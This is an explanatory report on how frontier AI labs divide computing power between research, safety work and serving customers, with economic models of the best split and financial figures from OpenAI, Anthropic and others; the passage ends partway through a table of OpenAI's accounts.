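# How frontier AI labs divide computing power between research and products, and what the division costs safety work

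## What labs use computing power for, and why there is not enough

Frontier AI labs are the companies that develop the most capable AI models. Five of the largest are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI. Each depends on specialised chips in data centres, both to develop new models and to run finished ones for customers. Time a chip spends on one job is unavailable for the other, so each lab has to divide its chips' time between them. That can mean choosing between more revenue this year and better or safer models later.

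The industry calls the computing power of these chips compute. Analysts measure it in dollars, in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour) or in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same total computing power. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. It works from disclosures of electrical power, financial filings and its own study of data centres, so the margins of error are wide. DeepMind's figure, for example, could be anywhere between 1 and 2.5 million. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

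### The uses of a chip fleet

Researchers test most changes to a new model's design or training data on a small model first, and they usually drop the change. A lab runs a great many of these experiments at once, because results on small models predict, imperfectly, what will happen on a large one. The lab uses other chips to generate training data. It has an existing model write practice problems, worked solutions or sample conversations, then throws out the bad ones and trains on the rest.

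A model acquires its general knowledge during pretraining. The chips process trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the model's weights (its internal numbers) so that it gets better at predicting the next token. This can occupy tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, and the chips have to exchange results constantly. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks such as programming jobs, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the chip time goes into producing the attempts, so the workload is more like serving customers than like pretraining.

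Research compute is all the computing power a lab uses to develop models, and is usually called R&D compute in company accounts. The final training run, which produces the released model, gets most of the public attention but uses a minority of the chips. Epoch AI notes that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other research.

Labs also use computing power to evaluate their models, which means running large sets of tests of a model's skill and of the harm it could do, often with many attempts per test. They use more for safety research, which includes alignment (trying to make a model pursue what its developers intend) and interpretability (studying its internal workings). The computing power used for evaluation and safety research is the lab's safety compute. Capabilities research, which aims to make models more able, overlaps with safety work. For example,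 training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell. Each source draws the boundary differently. The safety share, meaning safety compute as a percentage of some total, is also hard to interpret unless the total is specified. If research takes half of a lab's compute, then 10% of research compute is only 5% of all compute.

The remaining uses are forms of inference, which means running a finished model. Internal inference is for the lab's own staff and for research agents, programs that write code and carry out experiments with little supervision. External inference, or serving, is for paying customers and free users. Serving also requires more computing power to monitor for misuse, because additional models scan live requests and answers to flag, for example, an attempt to plan a cyberattack. This monitoring is safety work, but unlike safety research, it grows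 automatically with sales.

### Why supply lags behind demand

Demand for a model can jump within days. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in the two years before that. A product surge occurs when use exceeds the compute a lab has set aside for serving. The lab can then ration, holding demand down with usage limits, queues, delayed features or higher prices. It can also move chips out of research or try to get more chips, though nearly every step in the supply chain is slow.

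The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. It planned to spend up to $56 billion in one year on expansion, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*, and customers were still asking for more. New chip factories take years to build. The component now in shortest supply is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, use projected shipments of this memory to estimate how many chips the industry can make through 2027.

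A finished chip still needs a building, cooling and electricity. The cloud company CoreWeave disclosed in May 2025 that its hardware began earning income about three months after delivery, though by late 2025 it had cut this delay to weeks. Chip makers had sold roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that about 16 million of them were running if the typical delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. Permits and grid connections can take far longer. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* distinguished contracted capacity from capacity that is "actually powered, permitted and online".

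So labs sign contracts for computing power years ahead. In *Anthropic, Amended*, the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026) found that Anthropic's stock-market filing lists longer-term commitments of at least $29.2 billion for 2027 and $44.4 billion for 2028. A further $213.8 billion depends on other companies' financing, buildings or approvals, or carries termination rights. Money does not seem to be the immediate obstacle, as Hutcheson (2026) concluded in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* after studying Anthropic's buildout.

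Labs can get compute faster by taking over chips that someone else already has running. The five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so others had some to give up. Anthropic rented the whole of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI, now part of SpaceX. Compute obtained at short notice is more expensive, and Anthropic's filing lists $5.0 billion of it for a single quarter. It is also less secure, because from early 2027 either side can end the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice.

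### When a chip can change jobs

Research and serving mostly use the same kinds of chip. Engineers can often switch chips from research to serving within hours by stopping a job, loading another model's weights and routing traffic to it. This is easiest with chips used for reinforcement learning, data generation and internal inference, since that work already consists largely of running models. Pretraining is less flexible. Engineers can pause a run and resume it from a saved copy, but a run needs many thousands of matched chips with fast links between them, whereas serving can use smaller, scattered sites. Labs can therefore pull chips out of research during a surge in demand more easily than they can reassemble them for a large training run.

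Colossus 1 is a case where the switch failed. SpaceX wanted the site for its own model, Grok, but ran into communication delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres (Bloomberg, cited in Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). It then rented the site to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Because of such problems, a fleet's total in H100-equivalents can overstate what a lab can do with it.

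### Token demand against capacity

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (May 2026) examines whether the world has enough chips, a question that takes a good deal of guesswork to answer. It estimates how many tokens per second Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips could produce if all of them served one model. At the end of 2025 there were 3.4 million of these chips in about 48,000 racks, and they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate uses Kimi K2.6, a freely downloadable Chinese model with a trillion weights, as a stand-in for the closed models, whose size the labs keep secret.

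An answer takes two steps. In prefill, the chips process the whole prompt at once, and the speed of arithmetic is the limit. In decoding, they produce the answer one token at a time, and for each token they must fetch all 500 gigabytes of weights from memory, so the speed of memory is the limit. Serving many users in one batch spreads the cost of fetching. Take a batch of *B* users, each with a prompt of 8,000 tokens and an answer of 1,000. One GB200 rack then needs about 1.5 × *B* milliseconds for arithmetic and 869 + 0.5 × *B* milliseconds for moving data. The two can overlap, so the slower one sets the pace:

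time per batch = max(1.5 × *B*, 869 + 0.5 × *B*) milliseconds

Serving more users in one batch yields more tokens per second, up to about 869 users. Beyond that, the speed of arithmetic limits output, and adding users only makes everyone wait longer. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the threshold drops to 130 users.

Real hardware falls short of this. Epoch AI compared its fuller model with 111 measured runs of Kimi K2.5, a near-identical predecessor, and estimated that the hardware reaches 65% of its rated arithmetic speed and 30% of its rated memory speed. This lowered the estimated output of a GB200 rack from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second. All the racks together could then produce 20 billion output tokens per second with short prompts, 6 billion with 25,000-token prompts, and only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts. Coding agents often work with very long prompts, so the last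 figure is relevant to them.

Demand could only be estimated from proxies. Google reported 1.2 billion tokens per second, very likely including prompts, and an outside estimate for all providers was about 5 billion. The chips could handle that load with short and medium-length prompts. Epoch AI also extrapolated from heavy users. Reports of token use at Meta and token budgets at Apple implied between 1 million and 25 million output tokens per person per day. If every software engineer who uses AI daily (a little under half of some 30 million) used tokens at that rate, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion tokens per second. The upper end is eight times what the chips could supply with the longest prompts. The proxies were growing about tenfold a year while capacity grew 3.4-fold, so demand relative to capacity would roughly triple each year.

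These numbers are uncertain. Nobody outside the labs knows how large the models producing today's tokens are, and small models may account for much of the growth. The calculation understates supply by leaving out 60% of the world's computing power. It also overstates supply by assigning all the remaining chips to serving, when labs keep a good part of theirs for research. Capacity has since grown faster. Li's November 2026 follow-up, *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that capacity for the work agents do grew 4.6-fold, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. At that pace, tenfold annual growth in demand would still about double the pressure on capacity each year.

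### Signs of shortage, signs of a glut

AI chips were hard to rent for most of 2026. By May, the hourly price of a GPU, the most common kind of AI chip, had risen about 30% since the start of the year. The research firm SemiAnalysis found in *The Great GPU Shortage* that half the providers it asked had sold out of H100 and H200 chips, and customers had already booked all capacity due online until August or September. In September, *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) reported that "GPU supply has gone to zero". That month, Anthropic and OpenAI were looking at data center sites of just 20 to 30 megawatts, after a year of deals for hundreds of megawatts or more, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews (*Anthropic и OpenAI переключились на аренду небольших ИИ ЦОД*, 2026).

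In early December, however, brokers described AI startups that were quietly trying to pass on servers they had rented but didn't need, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. *Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (McKay, 2026) reports that one well-known startup was reselling compute even though its main business brought in tens of millions of dollars a month. It adds that a broker expected firms to rent out their chips between training runs, and that prices for multi-year rental contracts had fallen considerably. The commentator Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that Anthropic is handing chips back and SpaceX is cutting its rents, whereas McKay reports that Anthropic recently took on SpaceX's spare capacity.

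Rising hourly prices suggest there is no glut of computing power. At the start of December, renting an Nvidia B200 chip for an hour cost $8.92 on one index, up from $6.38 three months earlier, and $6.62 on another, up from $5.52. These figures come from Сизов (2026), *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено*, a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article. However, such indices mostly cover small specialised cloud companies, while the largest cloud companies dominate the market.

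Token counts have become a worse guide to the demand for chips. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reports that AI use has surged while growth in spending has slowed sharply, especially among the businesses that use AI most. Token prices have plunged, and a fairly cheap model now handles much of the work. A cheaper model usually needs fewer chip-hours per token, so token use can grow tenfold without requiring ten times as many chips.

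Both sets of reports may well be true. If buyers think the shortage will ease, we would expect chips to be expensive to rent by the hour and cheaper by the year. Also, the resellers are mostly startups, while the frontier labs have mainly been buyers. If spare chips become easy to rent at short notice, a lab will have less need to take chips from its own researchers when demand for a product jumps.

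### The claim in three parts

The suspicion that labs sacrifice safety and long-term progress to their products contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Surges take compute from research. When use of a product jumps, the lab moves chips away from its researchers, and does not get by with rationing or with renting more.

2. This slows long-term progress. The first claim does not settle it, because a lab that serves more customers earns more and may buy back more research compute next year than it gave up this year. Nor would everyone mind. People who favour pacing, the deliberate slowing of frontier capabilities, would count slower progress as a gain.

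3. Safety work bears a cost. A lab short of chips could shield its safety teams and cut only capabilities research, or it could cut safety first because safety research earns nothing soon. Safety teams could also go short in quiet months, with no surge to blame.

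## Economic models of the best split

Economists and AI researchers have tried to work out the best way for a lab to split its chips between research and serving, usually with one or two equations and some strong assumptions. Most of their models leave out safety research, though it is easy to add.

### Training a model against running it

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once said the company generated about 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion a year. Models at the time trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens, and training on a token takes about three times as much compute as generating one. A year of serving therefore used about as much compute as one training run. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that this similarity is not a coincidence.

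The argument depends on a lab often being able to reach the same quality of answer either by training a model more or by using more compute for each query. Suppose a lab uses 1 zettaFLOP (10²¹ arithmetic operations) for training and 100 for inference, and that ten times as much training would let it cut inference tenfold. It could then use 10 for each, reducing the total from 101 zettaFLOP to 20 with the same quality of answer.

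In general, let *T* be the compute for training a model and *I* the compute for running it over its lifetime. Quality stays the same as long as

log *T* + *k* log *I* = constant

where *k* is the percentage by which the lab must raise training to make up for a 1% cut in inference. The lab wants the smallest total, *T* + *I*. The condition makes *T* proportional to *I* to the power −*k*, so the slope of the total with respect to *I* is 1 − *kT*/*I*. Setting that to zero gives

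*I* = *kT*

If tenfold more training compute can replace tenfold more inference compute, *k* is 1, and a lab should divide its compute equally between the two. If it can replace a hundredfold more inference compute, *k* is ½, and a lab with 300 zettaFLOP should put 200 into training and 100 into inference. Splitting the 300 evenly would give a quality that the best split could match with about 283 zettaFLOP. The best amounts for training and inference would differ more than tenfold only if *k* were below 0.1 or above 10.

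Epoch AI took its evidence on *k* from a 2023 survey by Villalobos and Atkinson. The table gives the widest range over which each technique works, in factors of ten. Dividing the training range by the inference range gives an average *k*, which in turn gives the best share of compute for inference.

| Technique | Range in training | Range in inference | Average *k* | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
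| Training a smaller model on more data | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.7 | 63% |
| Looking further ahead, in game-playing programs | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1 | 50% |
| Pruning (deleting weights that matter little) | about 1 | about 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Making many attempts, when checking them is expensive | 1 | 1.45 | 0.7 | 41% |
| Making many attempts, when checking them is cheap | 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 33% |

Later work supports the exchange, at least for small models. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted formulas to 106 models with between 5 million and 901 million weights. They gave every model the same compute per question, so smaller models got more attempts, and counted a success if any attempt was right. The best model for a given training budget was much smaller than the usual rule of 20 training tokens per weight recommends, and was trained on much more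 data. The researchers then trained such models and confirmed that these did better. But their measure assumes that someone can pick out the correct attempt, and the tasks were simple. *k* also varies with the task. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) finds that extra inference beats extra training when the task is easy and a good grader is available, and that the advantage shrinks as tasks get harder.

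Extra training can also replace inference compute only up to a point. Qwen2-0.5B, a small Chinese model, was trained on 12 trillion tokens, about 1,200 times what the usual rule recommends, according to *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (2026). There is not enough useful data to train every model at that ratio. Epoch AI concedes that inference might still dominate a lab's costs once the lab has exhausted all such techniques. Its argument also assumes that labs know demand in advance.

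A bigger difficulty is deciding what counts as training. Altman's figures match only if *T* is the final training run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that this run took 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. If *I* equals *T*, serving should get only 9% of all compute when *T* is the final run, but half when *T* covers all of research. The model has no term for the experiments that make up the difference or for safety work, so it cannot be used to settle which reading is right.

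It is little help with surges in demand either. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI might automate the economy, treats training as a fixed cost and inference as a recurring one, which matters when use grows. With *k* at 1, a lab that expects four times as many requests should double its training compute and halve the compute per request, so that total inference compute only doubles. More demand is therefore a reason to train more, but only if the lab predicts it, because the model people use during a surge has already been trained.

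### Diminishing returns to each use

Epoch AI's argument takes the quality of the model as given and looks for the cheapest way to deliver it. A lab also has to decide how good a model to aim for. The usual assumption is that each doubling of research compute brings about the same improvement, however large the lab already is. If each doubling of serving also adds about the same value, then a lab with total compute *C*, research compute *R* and serving compute *S* is trying to maximise

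*a* ln *R* + *b* ln *S*, with *R* + *S* = *C*

One more chip in research adds *a*/*R*, and taking it from serving costs *b*/*S*. At the best split these are equal, which gives

*R*/*C* = *a*/(*a* + *b*)

The best split does not depend on the size of the fleet. If research and serving have equal weights, research should get 50,000 chips out of 100,000 and 500,000 out of a million. If research has twice the weight of serving, it should get two-thirds of either fleet.

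A lab can also be some way off its best split without much harm, as long as neither side gets too little compute. With equal weights, splitting compute 60–40 is as bad as losing 2% of the fleet and splitting the rest evenly. A 70–30 split is equivalent to losing 8%, and a 90–10 split to losing 40%. A surge changes the best split itself, because it raises *b*. If *b* doubles from an equal start, research's best share falls from a half to a third. A lab that moves chips to serving during a surge may therefore be making the best choice under this model.

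Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made part of this argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He described an imaginary lab that spends $100 billion a year on compute, half for training and half for serving, which brings in $150 billion. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, asked why a lab that believed in fast AI progress would not put more than half into research. Amodei answered that going from 50% to 70% would buy only 1.4 times as much training. Because returns are logarithmic, he said, the extra $20 billion might do more good in serving or in hiring engineers. He concluded that the best share was somewhere in between, "not 5%, not 95%". He stressed that the 50% figure was a simplification, not Anthropic's target.

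But he gave no formula, and he applied the logarithm only to research. In his example, each dollar spent on serving brings in three dollars until demand runs out. With a constant return, the best amount to spend on research is a fixed sum, not a fixed share of the budget. If a lab should spend $50 billion of a $100 billion budget on research, it should still spend $50 billion, or 25%, when its budget reaches $200 billion. The best share stays constant only if serving has diminishing returns too, which is plausible if a lab serves its most valuable requests first.

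Amodei also argues, without relying on logarithms, that a lab that served no customers could not raise money or sign contracts for next year's compute, and that a lab that stopped training would fall behind and lose its customers. This rules out both extremes but leaves a wide range of possible splits.

Patel was not persuaded that returns diminish so quickly, and *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) gives some reason to agree. It describes a company that chooses how large a model to train, how much data to train it on and how many tokens to sell. A better model attracts more buyers and sells at a higher price, but it costs more to train and, if it is larger, more to run. In one version of the theory, the highest price buyers will pay rises with the logarithm of quality. Actual spending on training has grown faster than would be profitable in that version, but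 its growth would be profitable if that price rose almost in proportion to quality.

So either buyers value quality more than the logarithm implies, or labs spend more on training than is profitable. But Hao and Merrill assume a company without competitors, and competition alone could explain the extra spending. Their result also depends on having enough data. If data is the limit, the most profitable amount to spend on training falls as chips improve, because the lab can train the same model on the same data for less money.

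### Serving now to do research later

The models so far cover a single period, so they leave out the chance that revenue from serving will later buy back the lost research compute. Take one dollar's worth of compute that the lab has already paid for and move it from research to serving. Let *m* be the revenue it brings in, after any costs that rise with sales. Let *s* be the fraction of that revenue the lab spends on research compute next year, and *h* the amount of compute a dollar then buys, compared with now. Research comes out ahead if

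*m* × *s* × *h* > 1

The rent on the chips does not appear, since the lab owes it either way.

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimates that OpenAI earned about $6 billion and spent about $4 billion on compute to serve its products while GPT-5 was its main model, from August to December 2025. That puts *m* at roughly 1.5. If compute prices stay level, a lab with this *m* has to spend two-thirds of the extra revenue on research compute to replace what it moved out of research. Suppose it moves $10 billion of compute from research to products and brings in $15 billion. If it spends half of that revenue on research compute, researchers get back $7.5 billion. At Amodei's stylised rate of three dollars of revenue per dollar of compute, the same move would bring in $30 billion, researchers would get back $15 billion, and the swap would pay off within a year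 or so.

The average combines paying customers and free users, who bring in very different amounts of revenue. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that free users took 40% to 50% of OpenAI's serving compute. Paying customers therefore brought in about $2.50 to $3 per dollar of compute, while free users brought in almost nothing directly. If a surge of paying programmers takes compute from researchers, the revenue can fund a replacement, but a surge of free users making pictures would mostly not bring in the money to do this unless they subscribe later or the company sells advertising.

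Other factors also lower the return. OpenAI owed about 20% of its revenue to Microsoft, which cuts an *m* of 1.5 to 1.2. Staff, marketing and administration cost about another $1.7 billion. Those costs rise little during a short surge, but they increase if the company grows to match it. Although chips improve each year, *h* can fall below 1 when rents rise, as they did in 2026.

Amodei said that building and reserving data centres takes a year or two, so the money from a surge in revenue may reach researchers late. Ordering early based on expected revenue is dangerous. He told Patel that if he bought compute for $1 trillion of revenue and got $800 billion, nothing could save the company. Fortune (2026) reported this as his reason for spending more cautiously than some rivals.

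The model's weakest assumption is that *m* is constant, because what a lab earns from serving depends on its past research. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before GPT-5's release. It then made about $2 billion in gross profit during the four months that GPT-5 was its main model. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken GPT-5 within three months. If a lab cuts research to serve more people, its next model may be late and customers may leave in the meantime. Rationing can also lose customers, because those who are turned away may go to a rival.

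Cunningham and colleagues point out that outside investors fund much of what labs spend, and Hutcheson found that the largest labs plan infrastructure costing far more than their current profits. If a dollar of new revenue leads investors to put in two more, *s* can exceed 1 and the case for serving gets much stronger. But investors also fund labs for progress in their models. Sevilla and colleagues note that even an unprofitable model can help a lab raise money by showing that the lab is advancing, and a lab that neglects research loses this way of attracting investment.

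Cunningham and colleagues put this into a larger model of AI progress, where capabilities raise revenue, revenue buys compute and compute raises capabilities. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%, and multiply the elasticities around the loop. If 1% more capability brought 2% more revenue, and 1% more compute brought 0.4% more capability, the product would be 0.8, and the loop would fade unless something else drove it. If the product were above 1, the loop would accelerate by itself. These figures are only illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones with any confidence.

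Labs cannot all expand this way at once for long. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic to keep growing their compute faster than the world's total through 2026, because other companies hold so much of the world's compute. Once the leading labs have most of the world's chips, their growth will depend on how many more the industry can make. Extra revenue would then mainly push up chip prices, and *h* would fall.

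### What researchers lose when compute is cut

To judge what a surge costs in progress, we need to know how far progress depends on compute and how far on people. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, proposed a formula in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to what Anthropic had reported about its Mythos model:

rate of software progress = labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

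Software progress means better algorithms and training methods, not larger training runs. Labour means how fast the staff work, with or without help from AI. If staff work at the same speed and research compute falls by 20%, the rate of software progress falls to 0.8^0.45, or about 0.90, of what it was. A lab that lost a fifth of its research compute would fall about three days behind over a month, or about five weeks behind over a year.

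Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs. If the large runs kept their chips, overall progress would slow by about 6%. Staff working 20% faster would make up for all the lost compute.

The exponents are guesses. Greenblatt calls values between 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would put the slowdown from a 20% cut between 6.5% and 14.5%. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models and their risks, similarly guesses that research and development would go twice as fast once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. That implies an exponent of about 0.55 on labour.

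Labs' spending is another check on how much compute matters. Cunningham and colleagues show that a cost-minimising lab spends a share of its budget on each input equal to that input's exponent. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay is about a third of the cost of training models, which leaves up to two-thirds for chips. This suggests that compute matters more than Greenblatt assumes. The comparison is loose, though, because salaries pay for more people, and hiring more people helps less than making the same people faster.

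AI agents complicate the formula because they do research labour but run on research compute. Cunningham and colleagues note OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If agents did all the labour, a 20% cut in research compute would reduce both the number of agents and the number of experiments, and progress could slow by as much as 20%. Cuts to research compute are therefore likely to slow progress more as labs automate research.

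The best split also shifts toward research when researchers become more productive, because each chip they use for experiments is worth more. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses Greenblatt's formula to argue that a lab in this position has a strong incentive to expand research compute in proportion to the productivity gain. He applies this argument to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI itself, whereas METR estimated 80%. If he is right, better research agents give labs a reason to use chips for research that would otherwise serve customers.

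### Whether labour can replace compute

Greenblatt's formula allows either input to make up for the other, at a steadily worsening rate. Others think one can replace the other much more easily, or hardly at all. A more general formula covers all these cases:

rate of progress = (0.45 × *R*^*ρ* + 0.55 × *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*), with *ρ* = 1 − 1/*σ*

Here *L* is labour, and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input replaces the other. As *σ* approaches 1, the formula becomes Greenblatt's. Above 1, labour and compute are substitutes, so researchers short of chips can choose their experiments more carefully and lose little. Below 1, they are complements, so new ideas are of little use without the compute to test them. At 0, they are needed in fixed proportions, and more of one adds nothing without more of the other. The slowdowns below assume that *R* and *L* both start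 at 1.

| *σ* | Slowdown from a 20% cut in research compute | Slowdown from a 90% cut |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 9% | 49% |
| 1 (Greenblatt) | 10% | 65% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 73% |
| 0 | 20% | 90% |

The dispute matters little for cuts as large as a surge might plausibly cause, unless *σ* is close to zero. It matters a lot for deep cuts and for cases where AI supplies nearly unlimited labour. If *σ* is 0.7 and compute is fixed, no amount of labour could make progress more than about 6.4 times faster. Under Greenblatt's formula, a hundredfold increase in labour would make progress nearly 13 times faster, and the speedup has no upper limit.

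Most of the argument has been about that second question, because it bears on whether AI could rapidly improve itself without more chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, thinks compute might not become a bottleneck until late in such a process, while Epoch AI holds that progress would stall early if the inputs are complements. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's reasoning that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research, but that it is about 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing. That figure is a fair starting point, though manufacturing is not much like AI research.

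Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure *σ* directly. They collected data on wages, chip prices, staff numbers and compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If labs buy much more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, compute and staff are probably substitutes. Their estimate of *σ* from this test was 2.58.

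But researchers need to test their ideas on models close to the size of the best ones, and those models kept growing. When Whitfill and Wu counted large experiments instead of raw compute, the result reversed. The price of an experiment had risen faster than wages, yet labs had kept spending more on experiments. The estimate of *σ* was −0.10, which is statistically no different from zero.

Neither result is strong evidence. Whitfill and Wu had no year-by-year figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one-third of training compute in every company and every year, which they list as a limitation. The later estimate for OpenAI, in which the final run takes only a tenth of research compute, suggests a very different ratio. The Cunningham paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote with others, calls the findings inconclusive.

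Modellers have had to rely on assumptions. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes an extreme one, that progress in algorithms depends only on experimental compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) considers only when AI labour can replace human labour, and leaves the division of compute among research uses to future work.

Labs could use their own data to get better evidence on whether compute and labour are complements. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of each, which would be expensive. They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If managers said that doubling either one alone would do little, that would be evidence that the two are complements.

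### Why a lab's best split may be bad for safety

The best split for a lab may not be the best for everyone else. The diminishing-returns model can include safety research as a third use with its own weight. With invented weights of 45 for capabilities research, 50 for serving and 5 for safety, the lab's best split gives safety 5% of its total compute.

The lab's weight for safety counts only its own gains. But a serious accident or misuse could hurt people who never bought anything from the lab, which economists call an externality, and a company can lose no more than it is worth. If outsiders gain four times as much from safety research as the lab does, counting everyone's gains raises the weight from 5 to 25, and safety's best share rises to 21%.

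Competition adds to the problem because part of the value of capabilities research lies in being ahead of other labs, and when all of them speed up, nobody gets further ahead. If 20 of the 45 points for capabilities come from being ahead, labs acting together would ignore those 20, and safety's share would then be 25%. In the interview, Amodei asked whether buying $1 trillion of compute a year would bring much more than buying $300 billion. Patel replied that it would if a competitor was buying $1 trillion. Amodei agreed that there would be some gain but thought the risk of bankruptcy mattered more. He later said that companies would compete to push their research budgets up.

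Anthropic has acknowledged that other labs affect its choices. According to Tom's Hardware, the company says it would pause development only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports figures on how the company allocates compute, along with other measures, and says the company would expect all of these to shift if labs coordinated on pacing. This suggests that the present split is not simply the one the company thinks best.

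The externality argument is incomplete, because outsiders benefit from products too. Cunningham and colleagues cite survey experiments in which people valued chatbots at far more than the companies earned from them. If everyone else also gained four times as much as the lab from serving and capabilities research, all three weights would rise by the same factor and safety's share would return to 5%. By this argument, labs underfund safety only if they capture a smaller share of the benefits of safety than of the benefits of their products. I think most people worried about catastrophic accidents believe this, but the models cannot establish it.

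The usual reply is that safety also helps sell products. A business will not give an agent access to its files if the agent deletes them, and a lab that suffers a public disaster can lose customers and prompt regulation. These incentives increase the weight a lab itself places on safety, perhaps considerably.

Customers pay for the safety they can notice. They can tell when an agent ignores instructions or leaks data, and can switch to another lab, but they can't easily tell whether a model would behave differently with more power or less supervision. No customer will pay this year for a study of risks from a model two generations away. When such research succeeds and the lab publishes it, rival labs can use the result without having paid for the compute.

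## Financial accounts and outside estimates of the split

Where outsiders have figures for a lab's compute spending, research took about half or more. The table covers OpenAI, Anthropic and two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The research share is spending on research compute as a percentage of spending on research and serving compute combined.

| Lab and period | Research compute | Serving compute | Research share | Kind of source |
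|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% | Investor documents seen by journalists, plus an assumption |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | roughly 50% | Press reports |
| OpenAI, 2025, payments to Microsoft only | $10.6 billion | $6.0 billion | 64% | Leaked audited accounts |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% | Press reports of year-end projections |
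| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | less than a third | over 50% | Stock-market filing for the total, estimate for the split |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% | Listing documents |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% | Listing documents |

Epoch AI worked out the OpenAI figures for 2024 and compiled those for Anthropic in 2025 and for the Chinese companies. Only the Chinese figures come entirely from published accounts. Epoch AI has estimated how many chips Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI each use, but not how each lab divides them.

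### OpenAI's accounts

Financial documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, and that journalists later saw, listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute amortised over "multiple years". Amortising spreads a cost over several years' accounts, so OpenAI had probably spent more than $1 billion on this research in 2024. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread and doubled the figure, bringing research and training together to $5 billion. Their combined share of compute spending does not depend much on this guess, since it would be 69% without the doubling and 77% with a three-year spread. The documents also relied on projections for the last quarter of the year.

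Audited accounts have since leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) gives the main figures, which the Financial Times verified. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Line in the accounts | 2024 | 2025 | Part paid to Microsoft, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 | – |
| Research and development | 7.81 | 19.18 | 10.59 |
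| Cost of revenue | 2.65 | 7.50 | 6.05 |
| Sales and marketing | 1.11 | 5.73 | 0.53 |
| General and administrative | 0.91 | 1.57 | 0.04 |

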